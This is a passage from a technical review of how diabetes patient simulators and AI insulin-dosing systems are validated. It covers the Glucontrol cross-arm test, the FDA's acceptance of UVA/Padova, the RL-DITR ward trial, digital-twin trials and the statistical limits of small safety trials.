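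Laudy suggests reporting the range of values that the data allow, and gives 60% to 100% for the share of people who benefit. The lower limit is too high. The distributions of the two groups overlap by about 80%, so as many as 80% of people could have the same score with or without the treatment, and as few as 20% might benefit. The 60% limit holds if people's scores with and without the treatment jointly follow a normal distribution, but the data can't confirm that.

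Laudy proposes a series of checks for the testable quantities. Developers first compare simulated and real outcomes for each treatment across the whole group, then within subgroups, and then person by person. Next they compare the simulated treatment effect with the effect in a randomised trial. Finally, they run stress tests, which include checking that the response moves in the right direction as the dose rises, like the dose-response audits described earlier.

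The framework also turns the measured mismatch into a limit on the error. Let ε be the largest difference between the simulated and real shares of outcomes below any given value. If outcomes lie between a and b, the error in the average effect is at most

2 × ε × (b − a)

For sensor readings between 40 and 400 mg/dL and an ε of 0.05, the limit is 36 mg/dL, slightly more than the average effect of a unit of insulin in the Manchester data. Good agreement on each treatment can therefore leave too much uncertainty to choose a dose.

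This limit applies only if the simulator is about as accurate for the new treatment as for the one it was tested on. Laudy adds a penalty for the possible loss of accuracy and expects it to be small for similar treatments, such as two doses of the same drug. But Vettoretti found that a 30% change in one bolus was enough to make a replay miss a low, which suggests caution even for similar treatments. Developers can't measure the penalty directly without data on the new dose. Laudy acknowledges that a simulator could predict every observed outcome perfectly and still be arbitrarily wrong about the alternatives.

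Laudy also says that the framework doesn't need the usual assumption that people who received different treatments were otherwise comparable. This seems too optimistic for ordinary records. If patients take larger doses before unlogged desserts, a simulator that matches their outcomes has learned the combined effect of the dose and the dessert. A randomised trial avoids this problem because it assigns treatments at random. Some researchers have used trial data to check virtual trials against another arm of a real trial.

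## Comparing simulated trials with real ones

A trial that compares two dosing protocols can test a simulator on doses that its training data don't contain. Developers fit the simulator to the patients in one arm, simulate treating them under the other arm's protocol, and compare the results with the other arm's real results. Held-out days can't provide this test, because patients usually follow the same dosing rule on those days as on the training days.

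In the earlier example, each gram of carbohydrate raises glucose by 4 mg/dL and each unit of insulin lowers it by 40, but a model with effects of 2.5 and 25 fits the usual doses perfectly. Suppose a trial randomly assigns similar patients to take 20% less insulin, so that a 60-gram meal gets 4.8 units instead of 6. Their glucose rises by 240 − 192 = 48 mg/dL, but the model predicts 150 − 120 = 30. If everything else adds noise with a standard deviation of 20, the average over 100 meals has a standard error of 2, so the 18 mg/dL gap would be obvious.

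The assignment has to be random to avoid confounding, and the comparison can check only group results, not a prediction for one person.

### The Glucontrol trial

*Validation of a model-based virtual trials method for tight glycemic control* (Chase, Suhaimi and colleagues, 2010) reports such a test, using data from Glucontrol, a randomised trial of insulin in intensive care. Severe illness can raise glucose even in people without diabetes, because stress hormones increase the liver's glucose production and weaken the effect of insulin. Nurses treat this with a continuous insulin drip. Protocol A aimed for a glucose of 4.4 to 6.1 mmol/L (about 80 to 110 mg/dL), and protocol B for 7.8 to 10.0 mmol/L (140 to 180 mg/dL). The drip rate could change after each measurement. A reading of 9 mmol/L, for example, raised the rate by 1 unit per hour under protocol A but left it unchanged under protocol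 B.

The data came from 350 patients at a hospital in Liège, Belgium. The model came from a group in Christchurch, New Zealand, so none of these patients had contributed to its development. The researchers left out patients who never received insulin, had fewer than five glucose measurements, or had little or no recorded carbohydrate for more than 48 hours. That left 211 patients, 142 from arm A and 69 from arm B.

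The model's central equation is

dG/dt = −p·G − S·G·Q/(1 + αQ) + (P + E − C)/V

where G is glucose, Q the insulin acting in the tissues, P the glucose arriving from nutrition, E the liver's production, C the brain's consumption and V the volume in which glucose spreads. The constant p describes how glucose falls without insulin's help, and α limits the effect of large amounts of insulin. All the constants have population values except S, the insulin sensitivity, which the researchers fitted separately for every hour. A virtual patient is this sequence of hourly values. To simulate a different protocol, the researchers kept the sequence and the patient's recorded nutrition and changed the insulin, as in a replay.

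The median error of the fit was below 0.25%, but this is weak evidence for the model because the records contain only 7,391 glucose measurements over 29,777 hours, or about one for every four fitted values of S. In a harder test, the researchers carried the latest value of S forward and predicted glucose an hour ahead. The median error was 4.3% in arm A, 2.8% in arm B and 3.5% overall, below the typical measurement error of 7% to 12%. However, they didn't compare this with a persistence forecast, which assumes glucose stays the same, and glucose may change little in an hour. When measurements were two hours apart, they checked the prediction against a value interpolated linearly between them instead of a real reading.

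The researchers then simulated each protocol on the virtual patients from its own arm and from the other arm. The table gives medians across patients.

| | Real patients | Own arm, real measurement times | Own arm, protocol's measurement times | Other arm, protocol's measurement times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol A: glucose, mmol/L | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Protocol A: insulin, units per hour | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
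| Protocol A: nutrition, grams of glucose per hour | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Protocol B: glucose, mmol/L | 8.3 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Protocol B: insulin, units per hour | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Protocol B: nutrition, grams of glucose per hour | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

The cross-arm test ran each protocol on the other arm's virtual patients. Their median glucose was almost the same as in the real patients under both protocols. But protocol A gave them more than three times as much insulin as their real counterparts had received, and protocol B gave them a third as much.

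### Matching glucose with three times the insulin

Chase and colleagues attribute the extra insulin mainly to nutrition. The protocols left feeding to the doctors, and patients in arm B received 2.6 times as much glucose as those in arm A. The virtual patients kept this nutrition, so protocol A had more glucose to bring down.

Measurement timing also contributed. In arm A, staff took 52% of the measurements that the protocol would have required in the simulation. The protocol can raise the drip rate at every high reading, so measuring more often makes the insulin rate climb faster. In arm A's virtual patients, using the protocol's measurement times instead of the real ones raised median insulin from 1.8 to 2.5 units per hour, a factor of 1.4. After allowing for this, the researchers estimate that the simulation used 2.4 times as much insulin to offset 2.6 times as much carbohydrate.

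The medians in the table also give a rough breakdown of the whole difference:

4.5 ÷ 1.4 = (1.8 ÷ 1.4) × (2.5 ÷ 1.8) × (4.5 ÷ 2.5) = 1.3 × 1.4 × 1.8

The factor of 1.4 is the effect of timing. The factor of 1.8 comes from switching to arm B's virtual patients, so it includes the effects of nutrition and any other difference between the groups. Neither timing nor nutrition can explain the factor of 1.3, because the patients, nutrition and measurement times are the same on both sides of that comparison. It must come from errors in the model or from staff who didn't follow the protocol. The second cause is plausible, since Glucontrol was stopped early for frequent protocol violations.

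The groups may also have differed in how much insulin they needed. Protocol B started insulin only when glucose was above 10 mmol/L, so patients with mild problems could go without it, and the researchers excluded anyone who never received any. Exclusions removed 106 of the 175 patients in arm B but only 33 of 175 in arm A. The remaining patients in arm B were therefore probably harder to treat, which would help explain the insulin differences in both directions. Chase and colleagues point out that the groups had similar illness severity, weight and starting glucose, and that insulin sensitivity varied similarly from hour to hour. Still, excluding patients according to the treatment they received weakens the main advantage of a randomised trial.

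The match in glucose is only weak evidence that the doses were right, because both protocols adjust the insulin until glucose reaches the target. Suppose a patient's glucose would settle at 10 mmol/L without insulin, and each unit per hour lowers it by 2 mmol/L. A protocol with a target of 6 mmol/L ends up giving 2 units per hour. In a simulator where each unit per hour lowers glucose by only 1 mmol/L, the same protocol reaches the target by giving 4 units per hour. If a doctor relied on the simulator and set the real patient's drip to 4 units per hour, glucose would fall to about 2 mmol/L (36 mg/dL).

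Frequent measurements would give staff a chance to slow the drip before that happened, but they can't take back a mealtime bolus. If a simulator will be used to choose boluses, checking its simulated insulin is therefore at least as important as checking its simulated glucose. A stricter test would give the virtual patients the other arm's nutrition and measurement times, then compare both insulin and glucose.

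### UVA/Padova and its acceptance by the FDA

UVA/Padova had a different kind of validation. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) lists three comparisons with clinical data, which checked that the virtual patients reproduced the spread of correction factors in real children and adults, glucose curves from a trial of continuous monitors in children, and curves from adults whom researchers had deliberately brought to moderate hypoglycaemia. These comparisons test whether the virtual population resembles a real one, but not whether it can predict the result of switching to a new treatment.

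The first virtual patients were based on data from people without diabetes. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) explain in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* that reliable parameter distributions existed only for adults without the disease. The developers kept the variation between people but shifted the averages, for example by raising the liver's glucose production. They then made children more sensitive to insulin than adults, and adolescents less sensitive. According to Visentin's doctoral thesis, the underlying model came from measurements of 204 healthy people.

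In April 2008, three months after accepting the simulator in place of animal trials, the FDA allowed a human trial of automated insulin delivery based on simulated tests alone. Kovatchev and colleagues argue that 300 varied virtual patients represent the differences between people better than a small group of animals does. Virtual patients can also undergo tests that would be unethical in people. In one simulated test, a faulty pump emptied its 300-unit reservoir at its maximum rate. A virtual patient with very high insulin sensitivity fell from 110 to 70 mg/dL in 37.5 minutes, while one with very low sensitivity took more than two hours.

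Kovatchev and colleagues warn against describing the FDA's acceptance of the UVA/Padova simulator as approval, and they stress that good results in the simulator don't guarantee good results in people. The agency accepted it for certain preclinical experiments. A developer can use it to rule out bad controllers and support an application for a human trial. The acceptance doesn't certify any dose, and it doesn't extend to a learned simulator fitted to UVA/Padova's output.

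The UVA/Padova simulator's scope was also narrower than many later uses. Dalla Man and colleagues state that the FDA had accepted the 2008 and 2013 versions for single-meal scenarios only. Users could simulate several meals, but the results wouldn't be realistic because each patient's parameters stayed fixed. Fox and colleagues' ten-day tests go far beyond a single meal. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) later extended the simulator's intended range to one day in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*. Sun and colleagues still list rigid modelling of exercise and limited handling of fat and protein among its weaknesses.

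Comparisons with real patients also led to corrections. The 2008 version underestimated hypoglycaemia, so the 2013 version made insulin act more strongly when glucose is low. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* (Resalat, El Youssef and colleagues, 2019) describes a check of the 2013 version against 24 glucose profiles from ordinary pump treatment and 24 from automated delivery. The researchers gave the recorded insulin to all 100 virtual adults and kept those whose results were closest to the real patients'. Even these closest matches spent significantly more time in hypoglycaemia than the real patients.

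Visentin, Dalla Man and Cobelli note in *One-Day Bayesian Cloning of Type 1 Diabetes Subjects* (2016) that, eight years after the FDA accepted the simulator, it had still not been fitted to data from people with type 1 diabetes. When they fitted it to 47 such people, insulin sensitivity was about 30% below the simulator's standard values, according to Resalat and colleagues. A planner that relied on the standard values would tend to give too little insulin. For example, if it expected 3 units to lower glucose by 120 mg/dL, the real fall would be about 84 mg/dL.

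### Virtual patients matched to trial patients

Resalat and colleagues built their own population of virtual patients from a mechanistic model and compared it with 20 people with type 1 diabetes who had used an automated controller for three and a half days. They matched each person with a virtual patient of similar weight and daily insulin requirement. The virtual patient received the same meals and exercise, and the same controller chose its insulin.

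The group averages were close. Average time in range was 78.1% for the virtual patients and 74.3% for the real ones, and average time below range was 3.4% for the virtual patients and 2.8% for the real ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with 20 pairs the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of agreement, as it was in Mujahid and colleagues' comparison.

The match was much worse for individuals. The time in range of a virtual patient differed from that of its real counterpart by 8.4 percentage points on average. The standard deviation was 5.1 points for the virtual patients and 8.1 for the real ones. Based on these figures, pairing patients at random would give an average difference of about 8.2 points if both groups follow a normal distribution. Matching by weight and daily insulin therefore seems not to have helped predict which patients would do well.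 In a second part of the trial, the controller could also give glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. The average difference was then 8.3 points, compared with about 10.2 for random pairing, so the matching may have helped a little.

Resalat and colleagues suggest several causes, including inaccurate meal records, sugar taken at unknown times to treat lows, and daily changes in insulin sensitivity. They consider the population accurate enough on average for testing controllers before a clinical trial.

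They also compared their population with the free version of UVA/Padova, using ten of the patients and a single day without exercise:

| | Time in range | Time below range | Time above range | Average individual error in time in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real patients | 74.5% | 0.8% | 24.7% | – |
| Resalat and colleagues' population | 82.6% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 15.8 points |
| UVA/Padova | 69.6% | 0% | 30.4% | 33.4 points |

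UVA/Padova's average time in range was within 5 percentage points of the real figure, and the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.67). But its typical error for one person was 33 percentage points, or about eight hours of the day. Part of this error is chance, because one day is a noisy measure of anyone's control. Still, a developer who saw only the averages would not know that the simulator was so unreliable for individuals.

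This test also has the same weakness as the Glucontrol comparison. The same feedback controller treated the real and virtual patients, and it can mask an error in the simulated effect of insulin by changing the dose.

### A testbed and a six-month trial

A simulated result can also differ from a trial's because both the patients and the treatment have changed. *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ren and Kouzel, 2022) used data from DCLP3, a six-month trial in 168 people with type 1 diabetes. Of these, 112 used the Control-IQ controller and 56 used a pump and glucose sensor without it.

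The researchers chose five patients at random, fitted two mechanistic simulators to ten days of each person's data, and kept the other 170 days for testing. They first ran the simulators with the recorded insulin. In the example they show, simulated glucose followed the real curve for six hours and then diverged. They attribute this to activity and food missing from the simulator's inputs. Six hours is long enough to cover most of a bolus's effect, but one example can't show how often the simulators did this well.

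Zhou and colleagues next let two controllers choose the insulin. Glucose was in range 93.49% of the time with OpenAPS, an open-source controller, on one simulator, and 79.46% of the time with a basal-bolus formula on UVA/Padova. In the real trial, it was in range 66.18% of the time. The 27-point gap between OpenAPS and the trial could come from the controller, from easier patients or from both, because the virtual patients had none of the unrecorded food and activity that disturbed the real ones. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless present the OpenAPS result as a sign of how advanced the controller is. The two simulated results are also hard to compare with each other, because each controller ran on a different simulator.

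The paper also reports a mean squared error of 0.00397 as evidence that the testbed approximates real glucose monitors and pumps. This error compares the insulin that OpenAPS would have given with the insulin that the real pumps gave, so it doesn't measure glucose accuracy. Its square root, 0.063, is slightly more than the trial's average insulin output of 0.061 in the same units. OpenAPS therefore differed from the real pumps by about as much as the pumps typically delivered. This is not a close match, though the difference isn't necessarily a fault, because OpenAPS uses a different algorithm.

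DCLP3 would allow a better test. Developers could simulate both of its treatments on the same virtual patients and check whether the simulated difference in time in range agrees with the real difference between the trial's arms.

### A learned model and the LEAD-5 trial

*Emulating real-world GLP-1 efficacy in type 2 diabetes through causal learning* (MacLellan, Petkov and colleagues, 2025) compared treatment effects in this way, but for drugs instead of insulin doses. LEAD-5 was a randomised trial that compared liraglutide (a GLP-1 agonist) with insulin glargine (a long-acting insulin) and with a placebo in people with type 2 diabetes. The main outcome was HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over the previous two or three months.

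The researchers trained a generative adversarial network on the records of 5,476 patients in Scotland. The network also learned a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others, so it could predict the outcome of a treatment the patient hadn't received. They then generated virtual patients who met LEAD-5's entry criteria, assigned 232 at random to each treatment, and compared the changes. A negative number means the GLP-1 drug lowered the measure more.

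| GLP-1 drug compared with | Measure | LEAD-5 | Virtual trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | HbA1c, mmol/mol | −2.62 | −1.21 |
| Placebo | HbA1c, mmol/mol | −11.91 | −2.58 |
| Insulin | Systolic blood pressure, mmHg | −4.51 | −2.99 |
| Placebo | Systolic blood pressure, mmHg | −2.53 (not significant) | −2.38 |

The model ranked the three treatments correctly for HbA1c, but a random guess would do so one time in six. It predicted less than half of liraglutide's real advantage over insulin and about a fifth of its advantage over placebo. It also predicted that patients would gain weight relative to their height under all three treatments, although liraglutide reduced body weight in LEAD-5. The virtual trial's 95% interval for the comparison with placebo, −2.78 to −2.37, is far from the real trial's, −13.99 to −9.84. The virtual interval is narrow because it reflects only random variation between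 simulated patients, not the possibility that the model is wrong.

Some of the mismatch comes from differences in the data. The records grouped all GLP-1 drugs together, and people taking statins or stomach-acid drugs stood in for the placebo group. The researchers also used the median of each patient's measurements over the year after treatment began, which may blur the effect. Confounding is another possible cause. If doctors gave GLP-1 drugs to patients whose diabetes was getting worse for reasons missing from the records, the model would learn to underestimate the drugs' effect. Assigning virtual patients at random can't remove that error. MacLellan and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured confounding could have affected the training.

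They then applied the model to real patients who didn't fit LEAD-5's criteria, and the ranking changed. The model predicted that a GLP-1 drug would leave HbA1c higher than insulin would, by 1.10 mmol/mol for people who had actually received insulin and by 0.64 for people who had received a GLP-1 drug. The predicted HbA1c was lower with the GLP-1 drug only for those in the placebo group, by 2.67. The researchers conclude that LEAD-5's main finding doesn't extend to all patients.

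That may be true, but the simulation is poor evidence for it. Where a real trial was available, the model's estimate of the benefit over placebo was wrong by more than 9 mmol/mol. The differences that reversed the ranking were about 1 mmol/mol or less, and there was no trial in these patients to check them. Doctors' reasons for choosing a drug also affected which patients received it, so the changed ranking could be a result of confounding.

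### An accurate prediction of a harmful target

Even a simulator that predicts glucose perfectly can't show which glucose level is best for the patient. In intensive care, for example, *Glucontrol*'s protocol A targeted about 80 to 110 mg/dL because a 2001 trial of 1,548 surgical patients had found that this range reduced illness and deaths. *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* describes how many professional organisations then recommended the approach, largely because of that trial and a second one at the same hospital.

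NICE-SUGAR, a much larger trial in several countries, found the opposite. *Diabetes and cardiovascular disease* (2014) reports that the trial assigned critically ill patients to an intensive target below 108 mg/dL or a usual target of 140 to 180 mg/dL. These targets are close to those of Glucontrol's two protocols. *The impact of early hypoglycemia and blood glucose variability on outcome* reports that, among 6,104 patients, 27.5% of the intensive group died within 90 days, compared with 24.9% of the usual-target group (odds ratio 1.14, 95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.28). That is about one extra death for every 38 patients treated intensively.

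Hypoglycaemia may be part of the reason. *Dysglycemia in the critically ill patient* cites an analysis of 6,026 NICE-SUGAR patients, 45% of whom had at least one reading below about 70 mg/dL. Of these patients, 82.4% were in the intensive group. Mortality was 23.5% among patients without hypoglycaemia, 28.5% among those with a moderate low (40 to 70 mg/dL) and 35.4% among those with a severe one (below 40). These figures don't prove that the lows caused the deaths, because sicker patients are more prone to hypoglycaemia. The higher mortality under the intensive target is stronger evidence of harm, because the trial assigned targets at random.

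A simulator could have predicted correctly that protocol A would lower glucose to 6.4 mmol/L, and a policy rewarded for time between 80 and 110 mg/dL would have learned to do the same. Neither the prediction nor the reward measures the patient's chance of survival. NICE-SUGAR's result applies to critically ill patients and doesn't mean that the usual range of 70 to 180 mg/dL is wrong for people with diabetes at home. But evidence for the benefit of that range also has to come from studies of patients' health.

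## Clinical trials of simulator-based recommendations

In a clinical trial of simulator-based recommendations, real patients receive the doses, so the results don't depend on a model of how patients would respond. The clearest example for a learned simulator is RL-DITR, which Wang and colleagues trained on their patient model to treat hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They tested it in stages, ending with a small trial on a ward.

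### Hospital records and the patient model

The records came from two hospitals in Shanghai and covered 119,941 treatment days between 2013 and 2021. The patients were on endocrinology wards to bring their glucose under control, and none had an acute illness or surgery. The researchers excluded anyone who used an insulin pump or took glucocorticoids, which raise glucose.

The hospitals served uniform meals, so insulin doses didn't rise and fall with carbohydrate as they do in most records from people with type 1 diabetes. This makes the effect of insulin easier to isolate. But confounding remains, because doctors raise the dose when a patient's glucose stays high.

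The patient model has three parts. The first is a neural network that condenses the patient's history into a hidden state, a list of 256 numbers. The second takes a hidden state and an insulin dose, and produces the next hidden state and a reward. The third converts each hidden state into a predicted glucose level and a probability that glucose is in range. Training penalised errors in both predictions. It also penalised differences between the hidden state calculated from recorded data and the one simulated from earlier data. For example, the hidden state for Wednesday lunchtime should be about the same whether the model calculates it from data up to Wednesday or simulates it from Tuesday's data. This second penalty discourages drift during a rollout, at least under the recorded doses.

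Wang and colleagues tested the model on held-out records by predicting glucose a day ahead, in seven steps. The mean absolute error was 2.13 mmol/L (38 mg/dL) on the internal test set and 2.28 mmol/L (41 mg/dL) on the external test set. The correlation between predicted and actual glucose was about 0.7 in both, so the predictions accounted for roughly half of the variation. With these errors, a patient whose predicted glucose is 110 mg/dL could easily be at 70.

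The researchers also compared the model's predicted total reward with the share of actual readings in range. The rank correlation was 0.80 on the internal test set and 0.73 on the external one, and they concluded that the model could serve as the environment for training a policy. However, these tests used only doses that doctors had given, so they can't replace a dose-response audit.

### Three terms in the policy's training

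The policy chooses doses from 1 to 40 units. In simplified form, its training minimises

− (reward after recorded doses × log-probability of those doses)
− (reward after simulated doses × log-probability of those doses)
+ difference between the policy's doses and the clinicians' doses

with equal weight on each term. The first term makes a recorded dose more likely if good glucose readings followed it. The second does the same for doses that the policy tried on the patient model. The third, the supervised term, pulls the policy towards the clinicians' choices, like the methods for staying close to recorded doses described earlier.

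Only the second term uses the simulator. The other two would train the policy to give sensible doses even if the patient model were poor, so we can't tell from a good result on the ward how much the simulator contributed.

### An error of 1.10 units

Wang and colleagues report that the policy's doses had a mean absolute error of 1.10 units on the internal test set and 1.20 on the external one, and that it outperformed several other neural networks and standard dosing rules. This error is the difference between the policy's dose and the one the clinician prescribed, so it measures how closely the policy agrees with clinicians, not whether patients benefited.

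Suppose clinicians gave three patients 10, 12 and 8 units of insulin when 12, 14 and 10 would have been best. If error is measured against the clinicians' doses, a policy that recommends the best doses has an error of 2 units, while one that recommends 9, 11 and 7 has an error of only 1, even though it makes the underdosing worse. A policy that copies the clinicians exactly has no error but does not improve treatment.

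An average also hides rare overdoses. The internal test set contained 42,037 insulin doses. If the policy had recommended 20 units too many for 1% of them, those 420 overdoses would have added only 0.2 units to the mean absolute error.

The researchers' second kind of evidence does involve outcomes. The closer patients' actual doses were to the policy's recommendations, the more of their readings tended to be in range. This pattern could arise even if the recommendations were no better than the doctors' doses. A policy trained to imitate doctors will usually recommend doses close to the doctor's for patients with steady glucose and predictable needs, and those patients will do well anyway. Larger differences will be more common for patients who are hard to treat.

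### Reviews by doctors

In the next tests, the policy and 15 doctors each recommended doses for 40 patients from one of the original hospitals. Compared with reference doses from a panel of three specialists, the policy's mean absolute error was 1.18 units, while junior doctors' was 1.46, intermediate doctors' 1.27 and senior doctors' 0.95. The panel also rated the plans for effectiveness and safety without knowing their source, and the policy again ranked between the intermediate and senior doctors.

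The researchers then used records from a hospital that had not been involved in development. The specialists compared the policy's plan with the treating doctor's plan for the same case and preferred the policy's in 64.2% of comparisons, and in 65.8% when they repeated the review at least two weeks later. This shows that their preferences were stable, but not that they were right, because no patient in either study received the policy's doses.

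In the third stage, endocrinologists at the bedside reviewed 40 plans for 20 current patients and could use the plans they approved. In the second review, after at least two weeks of working with the system, they adopted 77.5% of the plans, more than in the first. Wang and colleagues interpret the increase as growing trust, which can come from good advice but also from doctors getting used to the system.

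### A trial in 16 patients

The final stage was a trial on a ward at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai between June and October 2022. All 16 patients received doses based on the policy's recommendations for up to five days. Their other diabetes drugs stayed the same, they ate standard meals, and they had no scheduled exercise. Doctors reviewed the recommendations twice a day and adopted 90.2% of them.

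| | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose, finger-prick tests | 11.1 mmol/L (200 mg/dL) | 8.6 mmol/L (155 mg/dL) |
| Time in range, sensor | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time above range, sensor | 37.5% | 13.6% |
| Time below range, sensor | 1.2% | 1.3% |

No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, which the researchers defined as glucose below 2.2 mmol/L (40 mg/dL) or an episode that required another person's help. The sensor alarms were switched off and the doctors didn't use the sensor data to choose doses, so early warnings from the sensors can't explain this result.

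The improvement is large, but the trial had no control group. The patients had come into hospital because their glucose was too high, and their doctors would have adjusted their insulin anyway. When Wang and colleagues calculated the sample size, they assumed that glucose would start at about 11 mmol/L and fall by 2.5 mmol/L after clinicians optimised the insulin, which is the same fall that occurred with RL-DITR.

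A simpler system achieved a similar fall in glucose. *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a single-arm trial of a model that predicts the insulin dose directly from a patient's record, without simulating glucose. Over seven days, average glucose in 23 patients fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L. The two trials differed in length and in their patients, so they can't show which system is better, but they suggest that a fall of this size doesn't require a patient simulator.

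### What zero severe lows can rule out

Suppose that every patient has the same probability p of severe hypoglycaemia during the trial, independently of the others. The chance that none of 16 patients has an episode is (1 − p)¹⁶. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with zero episodes, we can set this chance to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) = 0.17

If the true risk were 17% per patient, a trial of this size would still have no severe lows 5% of the time. The real risk is probably much lower, but the trial alone can't establish that. The table gives the upper limit for larger groups, calculated the same way.

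| Patients, none with an event | Upper 95% limit on the risk |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 75 | 3.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits apply to one treatment period, which was five days for RL-DITR. A person who takes insulin at home for a year goes through 73 such periods. If the risk in each were 1%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one severe low in the year would be 1 − 0.99⁷³ = 52%. A trial would need about 300 patients with no severe lows to rule out a risk above 1% per period.

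The limit also applies to the policy and the doctors together. The doctors rejected about one recommendation in ten, and the trial cannot show whether those doses would have been harmless or caused severe lows.

### Digital twins for people with automated insulin delivery

A trial at the University of Virginia tested digital twins outside hospital, over a longer period and with a randomised design. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Adaptive Biobehavioral Control (ABC) in a Closed-Loop System*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, it enrolled 72 adults with type 1 diabetes who used an insulin pump with the Control-IQ controller. Each participant went through three phases:

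- two weeks with their usual system
- four weeks with added information about their glucose, such as daily profiles and the risk of lows
- 16 weeks with the same information, suggested changes to the pump settings every two weeks, and a web tool for replaying "what if" scenarios with different settings

The researchers randomly assigned participants to complete the phases in this order or in reverse. Both participants and researchers knew which phase each participant was in.

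The University of Virginia's *Interactive Artificial Pancreas Better Controls Type 1 Diabetes Using Digital Twins* (2025) reports that time in range rose from 72% to 77% with the twins, an extra 72 minutes a day. HbA1c fell from 6.8% to 6.6%. According to the announcement, users of automated insulin delivery typically plateau at 70% to 75% in range, so the participants improved on control that was already good. The announcement gives no figures for hypoglycaemia, which are needed to judge whether the new settings were safe.

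Participants who used the twin first could carry what they learned into the later phases, which would make the twin's benefit look smaller. For those who used it last, some of the improvement could come from experience gained earlier in the study. Averaging over the two orders helps balance general changes over time, but it doesn't remove the carry-over. HbA1c is a poor measure for comparing the phases because it responds slowly, and one phase lasted only two weeks and another only four.

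The clinicians' role in approving the new settings is less clear than in the RL-DITR trial. The registry entry describes automatic suggestions but doesn't specify who approved them. *From narratives to numbers and back*, a review of research methods in diabetes, describes participants trying adjustments on their twins and then making them themselves. The trial excluded anyone who had lost consciousness or had a seizure because of low glucose in the previous year, so it provides little evidence about the people for whom a bad setting would be most dangerous.

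Control-IQ also kept adjusting insulin throughout the trial, so it could mask a twin's errors, for example by reducing delivery if a suggested basal rate was too high. This adjustment is a sensible safeguard, but it makes the trial a much weaker test of the twin.

The university describes the twins as simulations of each user's metabolic system, which suggests mechanistic models rather than neural networks. In the UVA Center for Diabetes Technology's *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn't Automation* (2026), the center's director, Boris Kovatchev, calls for moving from metabolic models to AI that learns from data. The trial's results wouldn't automatically apply to such a system, because a neural twin can get the direction of insulin's effect wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the trial as a sign that twins are already moving into clinical practice, and so as a reason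 to check the twins' responses to treatment first.

### A randomised trial without a patient simulator

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with a control group, which the RL-DITR trial lacked. However, it tested a different system, the dose-predicting model of Chen and colleagues, which did not use a learned patient simulator. The two systems are easy to confuse because researchers at Zhongshan Hospital worked on both. Chen and colleagues trained their model to predict which insulin dose a doctor would give rather than how glucose would respond. They used 38,406 doses from 3,275 patients and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

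The trial took place at three hospitals in China and enrolled 149 people with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes. The researchers randomly assigned 75 to the system and 74 to senior endocrinologists with more than ten years of experience. Treatment lasted five days. Doctors reviewed the system's recommendations on their morning rounds and adopted 752 of 760, or 98.9%.

Average time in range was 76.4% with the system and 73.6% with the endocrinologists. After adjustment, the difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. Ying and colleagues had decided in advance to call the system noninferior if the interval excluded a shortfall of more than 6 points, which it did. The interval includes zero, so the trial doesn't show that the system was better.

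Time between 54 and 70 mg/dL was also similar, at 3.3% with the system and 3.1% with the endocrinologists. Neither group had a severe low, but with 75 patients, the upper limit on the system's risk is 3.9%. The doctors rejected only eight recommendations, so these results are closer to how the system would perform on its own than RL-DITR's results are to how it would. But if one of the eight would have caused a severe low, the system without doctors would have had one event in 75 patients instead of none.

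The study excluded people who had severe infections, severe heart, liver or kidney disease, or surgery during their stay. These patients' insulin needs can change quickly, so they would be a harder test for any system that learns from past doses.

Collections of trials don't yet provide the missing evidence. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched three medical databases up to July 2026 and found only seven randomised trials, including this one. They conclude that the systems are safe and feasible but stress that the trials were small and short. One trial tested a neural network that imitates an existing pump controller, in six adults for one week. Even if none of the six had a severe low, the upper limit on the risk would be 39%.

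### How a good result can hide a bad simulator

A system can help patients even if its simulator is seriously wrong. Suppose a patient has a glucose of 220 mg/dL and a target of 120, and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40. A clinician would give the right dose, 2.5 units. A simulator that puts the effect at 25 mg/dL per unit would lead to a dose of 4 units. If a supervised term pulls the policy halfway to the clinician's choice, the dose is 3.25 units and the patient ends up at 90 mg/dL, which is safe.

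This would count as a success in a trial. But if another developer used the same simulator without the supervised term, the patient would receive 4 units and their glucose would fall to 60 mg/dL. The trial would be good evidence for the first system, but that evidence would not apply to the second.

Feedback from daily glucose measurements can also hide errors, as in the Glucontrol comparison. A doctor who rejects the worst recommendations further protects patients.

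To find out what the simulator contributes, researchers would have to change only the simulator's role in training. For RL-DITR, they could randomly assign patients to the full policy or to one trained without the simulated doses. Tundra Space's trial listing *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* describes this kind of comparison for a different component, with 16 participants using an automated controller both with and without an added bolus system trained by reinforcement learning. Any difference beyond chance could be attributed to the bolus system, though not necessarily to the accuracy of whatever simulator the developers trained it on.

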